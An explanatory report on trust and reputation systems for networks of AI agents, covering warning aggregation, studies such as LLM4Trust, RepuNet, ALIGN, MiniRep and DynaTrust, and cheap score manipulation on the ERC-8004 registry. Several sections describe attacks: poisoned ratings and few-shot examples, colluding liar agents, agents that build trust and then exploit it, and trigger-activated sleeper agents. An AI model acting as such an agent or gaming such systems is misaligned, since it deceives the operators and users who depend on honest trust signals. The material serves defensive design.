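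The recipient should also find out whether the second agent read the first warning before forming its own judgement. An agent that expects an impostor may interpret an innocent question as suspicious, so even a warning based on its own observation can depend partly on the first warning. If an important decision needs a second opinion, the company can have the refunds agent assess the caller before it sees the support agent's warning.

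A subtler form of double counting occurs when agents exchange conclusions. Suppose the refunds agent receives the 8.3% warning, makes an independent observation, and reports a probability of 89%. The 89% already takes the support agent's flag into account. If the data-export agent receives both reports and combines them as if they were independent, it counts that flag twice, even though the refunds agent did nothing wrong.

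To prevent this, each reporter can send the strength of its own evidence separately from its overall conclusion. In the example, a malicious caller is 90 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (90% divided by 1%), a figure called the likelihood ratio. The recipient starts with the odds before any flag, 1 to 999, and multiplies them by 90 for each independent flag. One flag gives odds of 90 to 999, or a probability of 8.3%, and two give 8,100 to 999, or 89%.

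People can measure how often two agents share mistakes by investigating a sample of callers that both agents flagged. If only 14% of those callers are malicious, the recipient should use 14% as the probability that a caller flagged by both is malicious, even if assuming the flags are independent would give a different figure. Each pair of reporters needs its own sample, and a new one when either reporter changes its model.

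When the recipient can't tell where a warning came from, it is safest to assume that the warning is a copy. The recipient should then use only the strongest of the warnings that might share a source. This will sometimes discard a useful second observation, but it keeps the recipient from becoming more certain each time another agent repeats a rumour.

### Language models that estimate trust

All these methods need someone to choose a formula. A language model could instead read a list of who trusts whom and estimate whether one party should trust another. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. They described each network as a trust graph, where points are people or devices and arrows show how much one trusts another.

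They first gave the models small artificial graphs, usually with five points, and asked questions with a defined correct answer. In one task, the model had to estimate the trust along a chain, and the correct answer was the lowest value in the chain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 5% of these right without guidance, but 100% when the prompt included principles from research on trust. With the best prompts, the strongest models scored at least 97% on every task.

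These scores show that the models could follow a rule, not that they understood trust. Taking the lowest value is only one reasonable way to judge a chain. Multiplying the values is also reasonable, but a model that did so would have failed the test. In two other tasks the correct answer was always zero, so a program that always answered "zero" would have scored perfectly. Because zero stood for either distrust or a lack of trust, these tasks also could not show whether a model can distinguish a bad record from no record.

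The researchers then used five real networks, including Epinions and two markets where people traded Bitcoin. The full networks were too large for a prompt, so they gave the model only a small part of the graph around the two people in question, along with three solved examples. They compared three language models with several older methods, including graph neural networks, which learn patterns from large numbers of known trust ratings.

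| Network | Best language model, with three examples | Best graph neural network, with three examples | Best method trained on 80% of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advogato (software developers) | 67.3% | 51.8% | 74.4% |
| PGP (people who vouch for encryption keys) | 85.0% | 71.4% | 87.2% |
| Epinions (product reviewers) | 88.1% | 78.3% | 88.1% |

The percentages are the share of relationships each method classified correctly. Language models did much better than the neural networks when both had only three examples, and came close to methods trained on most of the data. This could help a company with a new network of agents and few past cases to learn from.

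The results from the Bitcoin markets are less encouraging. These markets resemble a warning system more closely because distrust was rare, with at least 90% of the ratings expressing trust. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the trusted and distrusted groups equal weight when measuring accuracy, so always guessing "trust" would score 50%. The best language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 65.2% in one market and 59.4% in the other. The best fully trained methods did little better, at 67.6% and 60.7%.

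Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of corrupting the information in the prompt. They reversed 30% of the trust ratings, reversed 30% and gave those reversed ratings recent dates, or put false answers in the three solved examples. The table shows the effect on DeepSeek-V3 in the harder Bitcoin market. With an uncorrupted prompt, the model scored 60.9 out of 100 there on F1-macro, which gives equal weight to finding trusted and distrusted traders.

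| Attack | Points lost | Points recovered by the researchers' defence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of ratings reversed | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 30% reversed, with recent dates | 22.3 | 14.7 |
| False answers in all three examples | 35.7 | 29.1 |

False ratings did twice as much damage when they had recent dates, because the models gave more weight to new information. A forgetting factor in the beta formula creates the same weakness, since a few recent lies can outweigh a long history of honest ratings. The defence filtered suspiciously timed ratings, added examples of manipulated data to the prompt, and corrected inconsistent ones. Even with the defence, the model scored about seven points lower under each attack than it did when undisturbed.

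False examples did the most harm, but an owner can protect three examples much more easily than a whole network of ratings. DeepSeek-V3 needed the examples in the Bitcoin markets, but it did slightly better with none in the three networks without dates, so a designer could leave them out there.

Newer models may be more accurate, since the most recent one in the study was GPT-5, which was tested only on the artificial tasks. The language models were also slow, needing several seconds to assess one pair, while the trained methods could assess thousands in less than a second. Wang and colleagues did not test hidden instructions, so their results don't show how a model would handle a warning containing text from an impostor.

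A designer can reduce that danger by using the language model only to read a written warning and fill in fixed fields, such as the conduct observed and the original reporter. Ordinary code can then discount each warning according to the reporter's reliability, remove duplicates and calculate the probability. Hidden instructions might still corrupt a field, but they could not change the rule that combines it with the other evidence.

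## Running a reputation system for agents

To combine warnings itself, a recipient needs to know how reliable each reporter is, but most agents won't have dealt with enough reporters to judge. Suppose the kitchen-equipment company, its supplier and 50 other firms set up a service that collects reports about one another's agents and publishes reputation scores. The operator has to decide who may rate an agent, what a rating must be based on, how many scores each agent gets, who keeps the records, and how to treat new agents.

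### Who may rate, and after what

If anyone can submit ratings, the operator can hear from any agent that noticed something, but a dishonest owner can invent as many raters as it likes. Accepting ratings only from parties that completed a deal ties each rating to a real event and makes fakes harder to produce. However, this rule also excludes an agent that refused a deal because the other side looked suspicious, and that agent may have the most useful warning.

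Appointed checkers could judge an agent's work more carefully than its customers do, but they cost more and might conspire with the agents they check. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning checkers at random and having others repeat the most important reviews.

The operator also has to decide what counts as an interaction. A payment is easy to verify, but two agents with the same owner can pay each other, and many exchanges, such as a question about a delivery date, involve no payment. A task record signed by both agents would cover those exchanges. Both should sign when the task begins, because an agent that behaved badly could block a complaint by refusing to sign at the end.

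### One score or one per task type

A single score is easy to use and draws on all the evidence about an agent, but success at one job may be poor evidence of skill at another. Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with two invented agents that compete to audit a program controlling $10 million. Alpha has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, but only ten security audits, which were checked by automated scanners. Beta has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate on the audits according to expert reviewers. A single score would probably favour Alpha. Their design, AgentReputation, gives each agent a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, so Beta's audits count for more than Alpha's debugging.

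A component called the policy engine then uses the relevant card to decide which agent gets the job, what data it may see and how thoroughly someone should check the result. An agent with little track record might have to put down a larger deposit, which it would lose if it performed badly.

Splitting a reputation into separate scores leaves less evidence for each one. Suppose the supplier's ordering agent has given 200 correct delivery dates but has handled only three refunds, all correctly. The beta formula would give it a refund score of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.4, compared with an uncertainty of about 0.01 for delivery dates. The operator should split scores only where the skills or risks really differ, and should publish the number of cases behind each score.

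AgentReputation is still an untested proposal. Chishti and colleagues list problems that a builder would have to solve first, including the lack of a standard way to describe a check or measure its strength.

### Who keeps the records, and how newcomers start

A central operator can correct mistakes, remove fake ratings and keep sensitive details private. But members have to trust it not to delete complaints about anyone it favors. Signatures don't solve this problem, because they show who wrote each entry but not whether the operator has left some out.

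A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single participant can quietly remove an entry. Chishti and colleagues would therefore use one to hold the fingerprints of the evidence. However, a false accusation would also stay readable, even after its author withdraws it. A central operator is probably better for 52 firms that have already agreed on rules, provided several members keep their own copies of the log and can spot a missing entry.

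A newcomer has no record, and because new names are often free, the operator can't safely trust it as much as an established agent. The operator could ask for a deposit, limit the newcomer to low-risk tasks, or test it. Deposits favour rich owners, building a record on low-risk tasks takes time, and an owner can tune an agent to pass a familiar test. Chishti and colleagues leave the best combination of these measures as a question for experiments.

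### Agents that remember how others behaved

Experiments with language-model agents have mostly tested whether reputation makes them cooperate. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a system called RepuNet and tested it with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1. It also assessed its own standing and decided whether to stay connected to the partner. If it felt strongly about the encounter, it could gossip about the partner to a third agent, which rated the gossip's credibility before updating its own assessment.

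The researchers used three situations in which selfish behaviour benefits an agent in the short term. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, but if only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In the second situation, agents chose whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, which could share the proceeds as promised or keep more for itself. The table shows how often agents cooperated at the end, averaged over five runs.

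| What agents could use | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made a much larger difference than gossip, which had only a small effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell to 9% when agents had neither reputation nor gossip, even though the researchers had described half the agents as altruistic. In the same comparison using two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, cooperation was 95% with RepuNet, and 10% and 25% respectively without it.

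Warnings may still be useful, even though gossip had only a small effect in this experiment. The 20 agents could meet repeatedly, so each could learn a lot from its own encounters, whereas the data-export agent may meet an impostor only once. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from information about others, because RepuNet repeatedly prompted agents to consider their own reputation, and that alone may have encouraged them to behave well.

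Ren and colleagues also found that about 90% of gossip in the energy-saving experiment was positive, and concluded that these agents prefer to share praise. But about 85% of the agents' choices were cooperative by the end, so they had little bad behaviour to report. A better test would measure how often agents that had seen bad behaviour reported it.

### The case for text and the case for scores

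ALIGN, the system in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), depends much more on gossip because its agents can't rely on meeting again. In its main test, the donation game, an agent decides whether to pay a cost, c, to give another agent a larger benefit, b. The two agents never meet again, so the recipient can't repay the donor, but it can post a message about the donor that everyone can read. In the next round, the donor becomes a recipient and depends on a stranger who may have seen that message.

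If strangers help only agents with clean records, giving costs c now and brings b one round later. Let γ be the value an agent puts on a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. Giving is worthwhile if

**γ × b ≥ c**

If helping takes 1 unit of payoff from the helper and gives the recipient 5, an agent has reason to help as long as it values the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. This argument fails if everyone ignores the messages or knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to help in a known last round, so nobody gains from earning a good record in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out help in every earlier round.

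Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, all instructed to pursue their own interests. In the donation game without a fixed end, six of the eight never gave when they couldn't post messages. GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With messages, the models gave between 60% and 100% of the time. The results for the least cooperative models varied widely between runs, and each agent decided only four times whether to give.

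When the game had a known last round, reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, as the theory predicts, but some ordinary chat models kept giving. A reputation system that works with cooperative chat models could therefore fail when the agents' owners switch to models that follow incentives more closely.

The agents wrote their messages freely, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no shared meaning for the digits. Even when the researchers told the agents that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than they did with written messages.

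An agent can use a written message to explain why another agent refused to help. Refusing a known cheat may deserve approval, but a score of 0 looks the same whether the agent refused a cheat or an honest stranger. Text can also express a standard that the system's designers didn't anticipate. Scores are easier to combine, compare and audit, and a number can't contain a hidden instruction. Zhu and colleagues compared text only with a single digit, so their experiment doesn't show that text is better than a set of scores with defined scales and reasons chosen from a fixed list.

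They also tested two liars, which always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised the other agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents that repeatedly refused. The liars didn't try to plant commands in their messages, though planted commands are the main danger of text for a language model.

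### Agents that earn trust and then misuse it

An agent can also behave well until its reputation gives it influence, then use that influence to do harm. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in debates, where several agents answer the same question, may revise their answers after discussion, and then submit them to a program that chooses a final answer.

Suppose ten agents have to find the centre of a circle. Seven give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three malicious ones give (3, 1). If the malicious agents have built up weights of 0.9 each and the honest ones have only 0.3, the wrong answer wins a weighted vote by 2.7 to 2.1.

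MiniRep therefore evaluates each answer as well as the agent's history. It measures how far other agents agree with the answer, and a small language model estimates whether the answer is correct. Another model checks for signs of manipulation, such as a sudden change of position during the debate. MiniRep then lowers the weight of suspicious agents and limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, so that ten copies don't count as ten independent opinions. After choosing the final answer, it updates each agent's record.

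The researchers tested seven kinds of attack on mathematics, programming and emotion-labelling tasks. Some attackers agreed on a wrong answer, others supported it with different arguments, and others behaved honestly until they had earned trust. The researchers also varied the models and the choice of malicious agents, which produced 112 attack conditions for each set of tasks.

| Accuracy on mathematics | MiniRep | Best alternative |
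|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.75% | 59.25% |
| Under attack, on average | 61.95% | 54.37% |

In 84 of the 112 mathematics conditions, MiniRep beat all the alternatives, which included simple majority voting, EigenTrust and the beta method. It also had the highest average under attack on three of the four measures used across the tasks, but its results without an attack were mixed.

MiniRep assumes that agents keep the same identities and that the operator knows which model each one uses. A company can arrange this for its own agents, but an open marketplace can't easily check what an owner claims about a model. MiniRep also needs every agent to answer the same question. If only the support agent has seen a caller, no other agent can independently confirm or contradict its warning. An operator that treated the others' silence as disagreement would penalize the support agent for reporting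 something only it had seen.

### What games leave out

These experiments show that language-model agents can use reputations to choose partners, that the prospect of a bad reputation can change their behaviour, and that they can sometimes discount lies. They provide much less evidence about risk warnings, because the victim of a cheat in a game knows for certain what happened. The support agent has to judge from a new bank account and a wrong address, and only 8.3% of the callers it flags are impostors.

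The games also contain many selfish agents, whereas in practice perhaps one caller in 1,000 is malicious. Shunning every suspicious partner may work well in a game where half the players are selfish, but in a shop it could exclude large numbers of harmless customers, a harm that cooperation rates don't measure.

Deterrence is also weaker outside the games. A player that cheats loses future help, but an impostor who has copied an order history may never need help again, and the bad reputation falls on the owner of the stolen account. An experiment on warnings would need to include a few impostors among many harmless callers with odd requests, and count both the thefts that warnings prevented and the customers that agents wrongly refused.

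### ERC-8004 and its three registries

ERC-8004, a standard for programs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, is the largest deployed attempt to give agents public reputations. It launched on 29 January 2026 and defines three registries, each a public record with rules for adding entries.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and links to a file describing its services. The number belongs to a token that the owner can sell. Because ratings attach to the number, a buyer also gets the seller's reputation.

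Reviewers post feedback to the reputation registry as a number with up to two labels, called tags, that identify what the number measures. They can also link to a file with details such as proof of payment. An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but any other account can, without showing that it has dealt with the agent. Reviewers can mark their feedback as withdrawn, and anyone can post a reply.

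The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the work, putting up a deposit it could lose for reporting falsely, or supply a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the right program. The registry was not yet in use on the main networks when Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every identity and reputation entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

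| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Typical cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
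| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The services in the second row are those declared in the files, although the study's abstract calls them "live". The share that would answer a request may be lower. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no link to a file. Some empty entries are legitimate, because an owner may reserve an identity before its agent is ready, and platforms register agents in bulk for their users.

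Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, looked closely at the first 10,000 agents, which were all registered within eight hours. Liu could retrieve a readable description for only 72. One account wrote 645 of the group's 980 feedback records, though Liu cautions that such concentration doesn't prove malice.

### Scores that one record can change

The registry's numbers are also hard to compare. Reviewers have used them for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, the scales differ even within one tag, "review". The tags give agents something like the separate scores in AgentReputation, but without agreed definitions, a 4 might be nearly perfect (out of 5) or terrible (out of 100).

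The registry's own summary function takes a simple average of the feedback from whichever reviewers the reader selects. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m. An attacker who wants to move the average to a target, t, can do it by adding one rating of

**(n + 1) × t − n × m**

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero, and the registry would accept it because it allows values up to 10³⁸ in either direction.

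Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this trick, but attackers could still raise an agent's average by adding high ratings. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four new ratings of 100 to reach 90. On each of the three blockchains, the median agent with ratings that appeared to be out of 100 needed only one new rating of 100 to reach that average.

Manipulating a score costs only the network fee for posting a record. On Base this fee was typically $0.0027, while the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times as much. Manipulation is therefore cheap, but an attacker wouldn't necessarily gain $0.70 by changing a score. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone had lost money by relying on these scores.

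### How the researchers inferred coordination

A new blockchain account needs currency to pay fees, and another account usually has to send it. Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first funded each reviewer, then that account's first funder, and so on as far back as they could. If several reviewers traced back to the same source, the researchers flagged them as coordinated. They also linked accounts across the three blockchains.

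This method can flag innocent people. Two strangers may both receive currency from the same exchange's account, and a platform may pay the first fees for all its users. The published rule excludes smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders but doesn't mention excluding exchanges. Tracing funds back several steps makes such accidental links more likely. The method can also miss a careful attacker who funds each account from a different source. Xiong and colleagues give no error rate, so the percentages of flagged reviewers only estimate shared funding, and the share who cheated could be lower or higher.

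The reviewers' behaviour provides stronger evidence in some cases. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, and 73% of them gave a score of 70. This group wrote about three quarters of all feedback on that blockchain, so most of the feedback there would remain suspect even if the method had wrongly flagged many smaller groups. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more.

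Automated feedback can be honest; for example, a company might use many accounts to check whether agents are online. But such feedback doesn't represent many independent opinions.

Removing the flagged feedback usually left an agent with no score. On Base, 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents had no feedback left. Among the agents that kept some, the median score on Ethereum fell by 11 points, which suggests that coordinated reviewers had inflated it. On BNB Smart Chain, the median rose by about nine points, which could mean that reviewers had deliberately lowered those agents' scores or that an automated program had given every agent a score of 70.

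### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues propose a repair for each weakness. The last column of the table shows what the ERC-8004 specification already provides.

| Weakness | Proposed repair | What the specification provides |
|---|---|---|
| Empty entries look like working agents | One standard test for a live agent; hide those that fail it and give them no reputation | The information needed for a test, but no agreed test |
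| Ratings use different scales | A registry that gives each tag a unit, a range and a direction | Free choice of tags; readers can select one tag |
| One record can change the average | A median or trimmed average, with limits on each rating and reviewer | Readers choose which reviewers to include; outside services handle complex scoring |
| Feedback needs no real interaction | Require a verifiable payment or task, or at least count supported and unsupported feedback separately | An optional proof of payment that the registry doesn't check |
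| Fake feedback is cheap | A deposit that reviewers can lose in a dispute, or more weight for larger payments | Validation backed by deposits for valuable tasks, not yet in use |
| One party can control many reviewers | Group reviewers by funder or verified identity and limit each group's influence | A ban on rating an agent from its owner's or operator's account |

The researchers sent their findings to the standard's proposers at Ethereum and revised the paper after receiving comments. The paper doesn't describe the comments, so it is unclear which repairs the proposers accept. The specification addresses part of the criticism by warning that an average over all reviewers is easy to manipulate and leaving scoring to other services. Xiong and colleagues reply that the expected system for judging reviewers doesn't exist yet, and that outside services would still have to work with the same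 doubtful feedback.

Some developers have already made partial fixes. Helixa, a service on Base, doesn't use the registry's average and calculates its own score out of 100. Nuwa's modified version of the registry limits ratings to the same range. These changes help only the people who use Helixa or Nuwa's version.

Nobody has tested the full set of repairs against attackers who adapt to it. A median resists a few extreme ratings, but it fails when most of the ratings are fake, as they may be on two of the three blockchains. Deposits require somebody to judge disputes, and an open network has no obvious judge. Limits on each funder could silence honest reviewers who happen to use the same exchange.

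Proof of payment also needs verification. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback that claimed to include such proof, the same share as for feedback with no evidence. The registry would have to confirm that the reviewer paid the agent before rating it.

Even then, a payment requirement would suit customer reviews better than risk warnings, because an agent that recognises a fraud and refuses to pay has no payment to prove. Reviewers on Base already use tags such as "contractrisk" and "counterparty", so the registry partly serves as a shared risk record. An operator that wants warnings from agents that refused to pay should accept other evidence, such as the signed record of a task the agent began and then abandoned.

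## Acting on a warning and lifting it

After weighing a warning, an agent still has to decide how to act on it. Suppose the support agent has warned the refunds agent about account 48213, giving an 8% probability of an impostor, and the caller wants $400 sent to the new bank account. The refunds agent has several options between paying and locking the caller out.

### Five responses to the same warning

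The most severe response is isolation, which cuts a subject off from other agents or from tools because of a risk judgement. The table compares it with four milder responses. The amounts are illustrative and assume that a code sent to the phone on file stops 80% of impostors, as in the earlier examples, and that a staff member spots 95%.

| Response | Loss if the caller is an impostor | Cost if the caller is genuine | Cheapest when the probability of an impostor is |
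|---|---|---|---|
| Log the warning and pay | $400 | $0 | Below 0.6% |
| Ask for a code | $80 | $2 | 0.6% to 9% |
| Pay $50 now and hold the rest for a week | $50 | $5 | 9% to 19% |
| Have a person approve the payment | $20 | $12 | 19% to 84% |
| Isolate the account from every agent | $0 | $120 | Above 84% |

The last column extends the sharing rule's arithmetic to more than two choices. If p is the probability of an impostor, the average cost of each response is p × the loss + (1 − p) × the cost to a genuine customer. For account 48213, the average cost is $8.44 for asking for a code, $8.72 for holding most of the money, $12.66 for requiring a person's approval, $33 for paying at once, and $110 for isolating the account.

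The boundaries depend on the amount at stake. For a $20 refund, logging the warning and paying is cheapest until the probability reaches 11%, so the same warning wouldn't justify even asking for a code.

The agent should also consider which mistakes it can undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design from Google DeepMind, bases the response to a failure on whether the task is reversible. If it is, the system can automatically give the task to another agent. If the task is irreversible and important, the system should stop the task or call in a person.

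A bank transfer is hard to recover, but the refunds agent can release a held payment at any time, so holding the money lets the company pay or refuse after someone has checked. Isolation can do lasting harm even though an administrator can restore an account in seconds. A caterer who couldn't order an oven part before a weekend of bookings, for example, has still lost that weekend's business. The company should therefore put a short time limit on isolation and have a person review each case before extending it.

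Staff time limits how often agents can ask for approval. The support agent's detector flags 1,089 of every 100,000 callers, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which reviewers who see too many requests start to approve them out of habit. The 95% detection rate in the table would then be far too high.

### Graduated authority

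The company also needs standing limits for agents it deals with repeatedly, such as the supplier's ordering agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, under which an agent's freedom depends on how far others trust it. An agent that has earned little trust works under compulsory oversight, with a cap on the value of each transaction, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention.

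In this design, reputation is an agent's public history, and trust is a private threshold that each delegator sets for a particular task. The company could let a well-regarded agent reorder whisks but still refuse it access to customer records. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation with simple, low-risk work, so a cap should rise only with the value of the work the agent has done well.

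For sensitive work, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only for the duration of one task, with a person's approval where appropriate. They also propose circuit breakers that would cancel an agent's active credentials along the whole delegation chain if its reputation suddenly dropped or a detector flagged its behaviour. This would contain a compromised agent quickly, but an attacker could also stop the chain by lowering an agent's reputation with false reports. The paper contains no experiment on either mechanism.

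*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can restrict an agent before it has done any harm. A model forecasts each agent's behaviour, and if the predicted risk passes 0.7, software on a blockchain can bar the agent from upcoming tasks and open a dispute procedure. The researchers compared their detector with two others on six kinds of attack, using F1, a score that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. Their detector's average score was 15.0% higher than one detector's and 16.6% higher than the other's, but they don't report how many harmless agents the system would have barred. Opening the dispute along with the restriction is worth copying, since the agent's owner doesn't have to find out how to appeal.

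### How DynaTrust isolates and replaces an agent

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines scoring, isolation and replacement in one automatic system. It targets sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger makes them malicious. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1.0. A small language model screens each instruction that one agent sends to another, lets the clearly harmless ones through, and refers the rest to a jury of other agents. DynaTrust picks jurors whose roles fit the subject and whose own trust scores are high enough.

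Each juror rates the instruction's risk and its own confidence from 0 to 1. A risk above 0.85 counts as a vote for "harmful". Each vote's weight is the juror's trust score multiplied by its confidence, and the overall risk is the "harmful" votes' share of the total weight. Suppose a juror with a trust score and confidence of 0.9 votes "harmful", and two jurors with weights of 0.4 each disagree. The overall risk is 0.81 / 1.61, or about 0.5, so one trusted and confident juror can balance two others.

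DynaTrust then updates the sender's score with a variant of the beta formula, in which bad outcomes count for much more than good ones. If α is the total weight of the good outcomes and β that of the bad ones, the score is

**α / (α + β)**

Suppose α is 21, β is zero, and each bad outcome counts as much as ten good ones. One harmful instruction lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.68, and the agent then needs 69 harmless ones to get back to 0.9. From 1.0, five harmful instructions in a row lower the score to just below 0.3, the threshold for isolation. DynaTrust then creates a replica with the same role and abilities but without the old agent's memory. It connects the replica to the old agent's neighbours and cuts the old agent off.

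Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of coding agents, using four multi-agent frameworks and five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They mixed attacks with ordinary programming problems at a ratio of one to five. They compared DynaTrust with an earlier defence, AgentShield, and with a zero-trust rule that isolated an agent after a single failed check.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
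|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| AgentShield | 48.7% | – | – |
| Zero-trust rule | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The first column excludes attacks that the models refused without any help, about 7% of the total. DynaTrust blocked slightly fewer attacks than the zero-trust rule, but agents using it completed almost as many tasks as they did with no defence. It blocked between 85.4% and 99.0% of attacks, depending on the framework and model. The paper's summary is slightly inconsistent with these results. It puts the share of attacks blocked above 86% in every case, and the gain over AgentShield at 41.7%, although the two averages differ by 43.7 percentage points.

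The running trust scores seem to account for much of DynaTrust's accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed them, the system wrongly flagged 3.9% to 10.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 1.3% to 3.9% for the full system. As with the support agent's detector, most of the full system's flags would still be wrong where attacks are rare. With one attack in 1,000 tasks, only about 4% of flags would be right at its average detection and false-alarm rates.

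Li and colleagues also followed one team for 100 turns, 20 of which contained attacks. The sleeper agent's score fell sharply after attacks at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered in between. DynaTrust isolated the agent only at turn 69, when its score reached 0.226. The replica's score reached about 0.95 almost immediately, and it blocked another attack at turn 89. This slow response avoids isolating agents that make occasional mistakes, but it also leaves a real sleeper connected for a long time. Until the sleeper is isolated, the team depends on the jury to catch each harmful instruction.

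### Three weak assumptions

Starting every agent at 1.0 is reasonable if the company creates all its agents itself. In an open network, it would reward whitewashing, where an agent re-registers to escape a bad record. A newly registered agent would also outrank an honest, long-established one with a single mistake on its record. A designer could instead start unfamiliar agents at a middling score with a low transaction cap.

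Jurors' votes change other agents' scores, and those scores decide who can serve on later juries. A group of malicious agents that gained a majority could therefore lower honest agents' scores until none of them qualified. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs most of the selected jurors to be honest. The weights also favour jurors that claim to be certain, whether or not they are usually right. The company could reduce both problems by having people check a sample of verdicts and choosing jurors based on the results.

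Replacing an agent works only if the fault was in the memory that DynaTrust discards. A replica keeps any fault in the model or the written instructions, and starts again with a high score. The experiment didn't test this, because a separate model generated the malicious messages and code that the sleeper agents sent. A safer replica would run on a different model and begin with narrow permissions.

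A company that isolates a customer or another firm's agent by mistake needs a way to restore access, because it can't replace either one as it can its own agents.

### Why a score stays low, and how decay raises it

An isolated subject gets no chance to improve its score. Suppose the ordering agent rates the courier's booking agent 0.2 after one good collection and seven bad ones, and stops using it. If the courier fixes the fault the next day, the rating will still be 0.2 a year later, because the ordering agent will have seen no further collections.

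A designer can let old evidence lose weight at a steady rate, known as decay. With a half-life of h days, a report that is t days old keeps this fraction of its original weight:

**(1/2)^(t / h)**

With a half-life of 30 days, a report keeps an eighth of its weight after 90 days. The booking agent's record then counts as 0.125 good outcomes and 0.875 bad ones, and the beta formula gives a rating of 0.375.

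Decay moves the rating towards 0.5, the value for a subject with no history, and never beyond it. This is appropriate because the passage of time means only that the old evidence may no longer apply. Decay also lets an offender wait out a bad record, so evidence of a confirmed theft should have a much longer half-life than evidence of a late collection.

Some warnings should not fade gradually. The one about account 48213 expires after a day, while agents should reject a stolen key permanently.

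### One threshold for isolating and another for restoring

If the ordering agent isolated the booking agent when its rating fell below 0.3 and restored it as soon as the rating rose above 0.3, one more failure could isolate it again. Small changes in the rating would repeatedly isolate and restore the booking agent, and other agents would have to keep changing their plans. Setting the threshold for restoring an agent well above the threshold for isolating it prevents this.

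Internet routers have used the same idea for decades. They exchange lists of the networks they can reach, and a route that keeps appearing and disappearing makes many routers repeat their calculations. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) describes a standard method for suppressing such routes without delaying stable ones. Each change adds to a route's penalty, which then decays. Under the default settings in Extreme Networks' *BGP4 Route Flap Dampening*, a router stops using a route when its penalty exceeds 2,000 and can use it again when the penalty falls below 750. The penalty halves every 15 minutes, so a route that stops changing when its penalty is just over 2,000 is out of use for about 21 minutes.

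In Nokia's version, a route returns once its penalty has fallen far enough, but only if it is still reachable. An agent's return could similarly require both a current check and the passage of time. A router manual, *BGP route flap dampening*, no longer recommends using the method, so a designer should test any thresholds on past cases before relying on them.

Suppose the ordering agent isolates another agent when its rating falls below 0.3 and restores it when the rating rises above 0.6. Decay alone can never restore the booking agent, because it can't raise the rating above 0.5. The ordering agent also has to give it supervised trial tasks, such as low-value collections with another courier on standby. If the trials began immediately, the booking agent would need more than ten successes in a row to be restored. After 90 days of decay, two successes would raise its rating to 0.625.

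Two good trials might be too few before an expensive delivery, so the designer could also set a minimum number of trials. Under graduated authority, the booking agent could return with a low cap that rises as it succeeds. Trials are best at catching faults that appear in ordinary work, since a sleeper agent would behave well in any trial that lacked its trigger.

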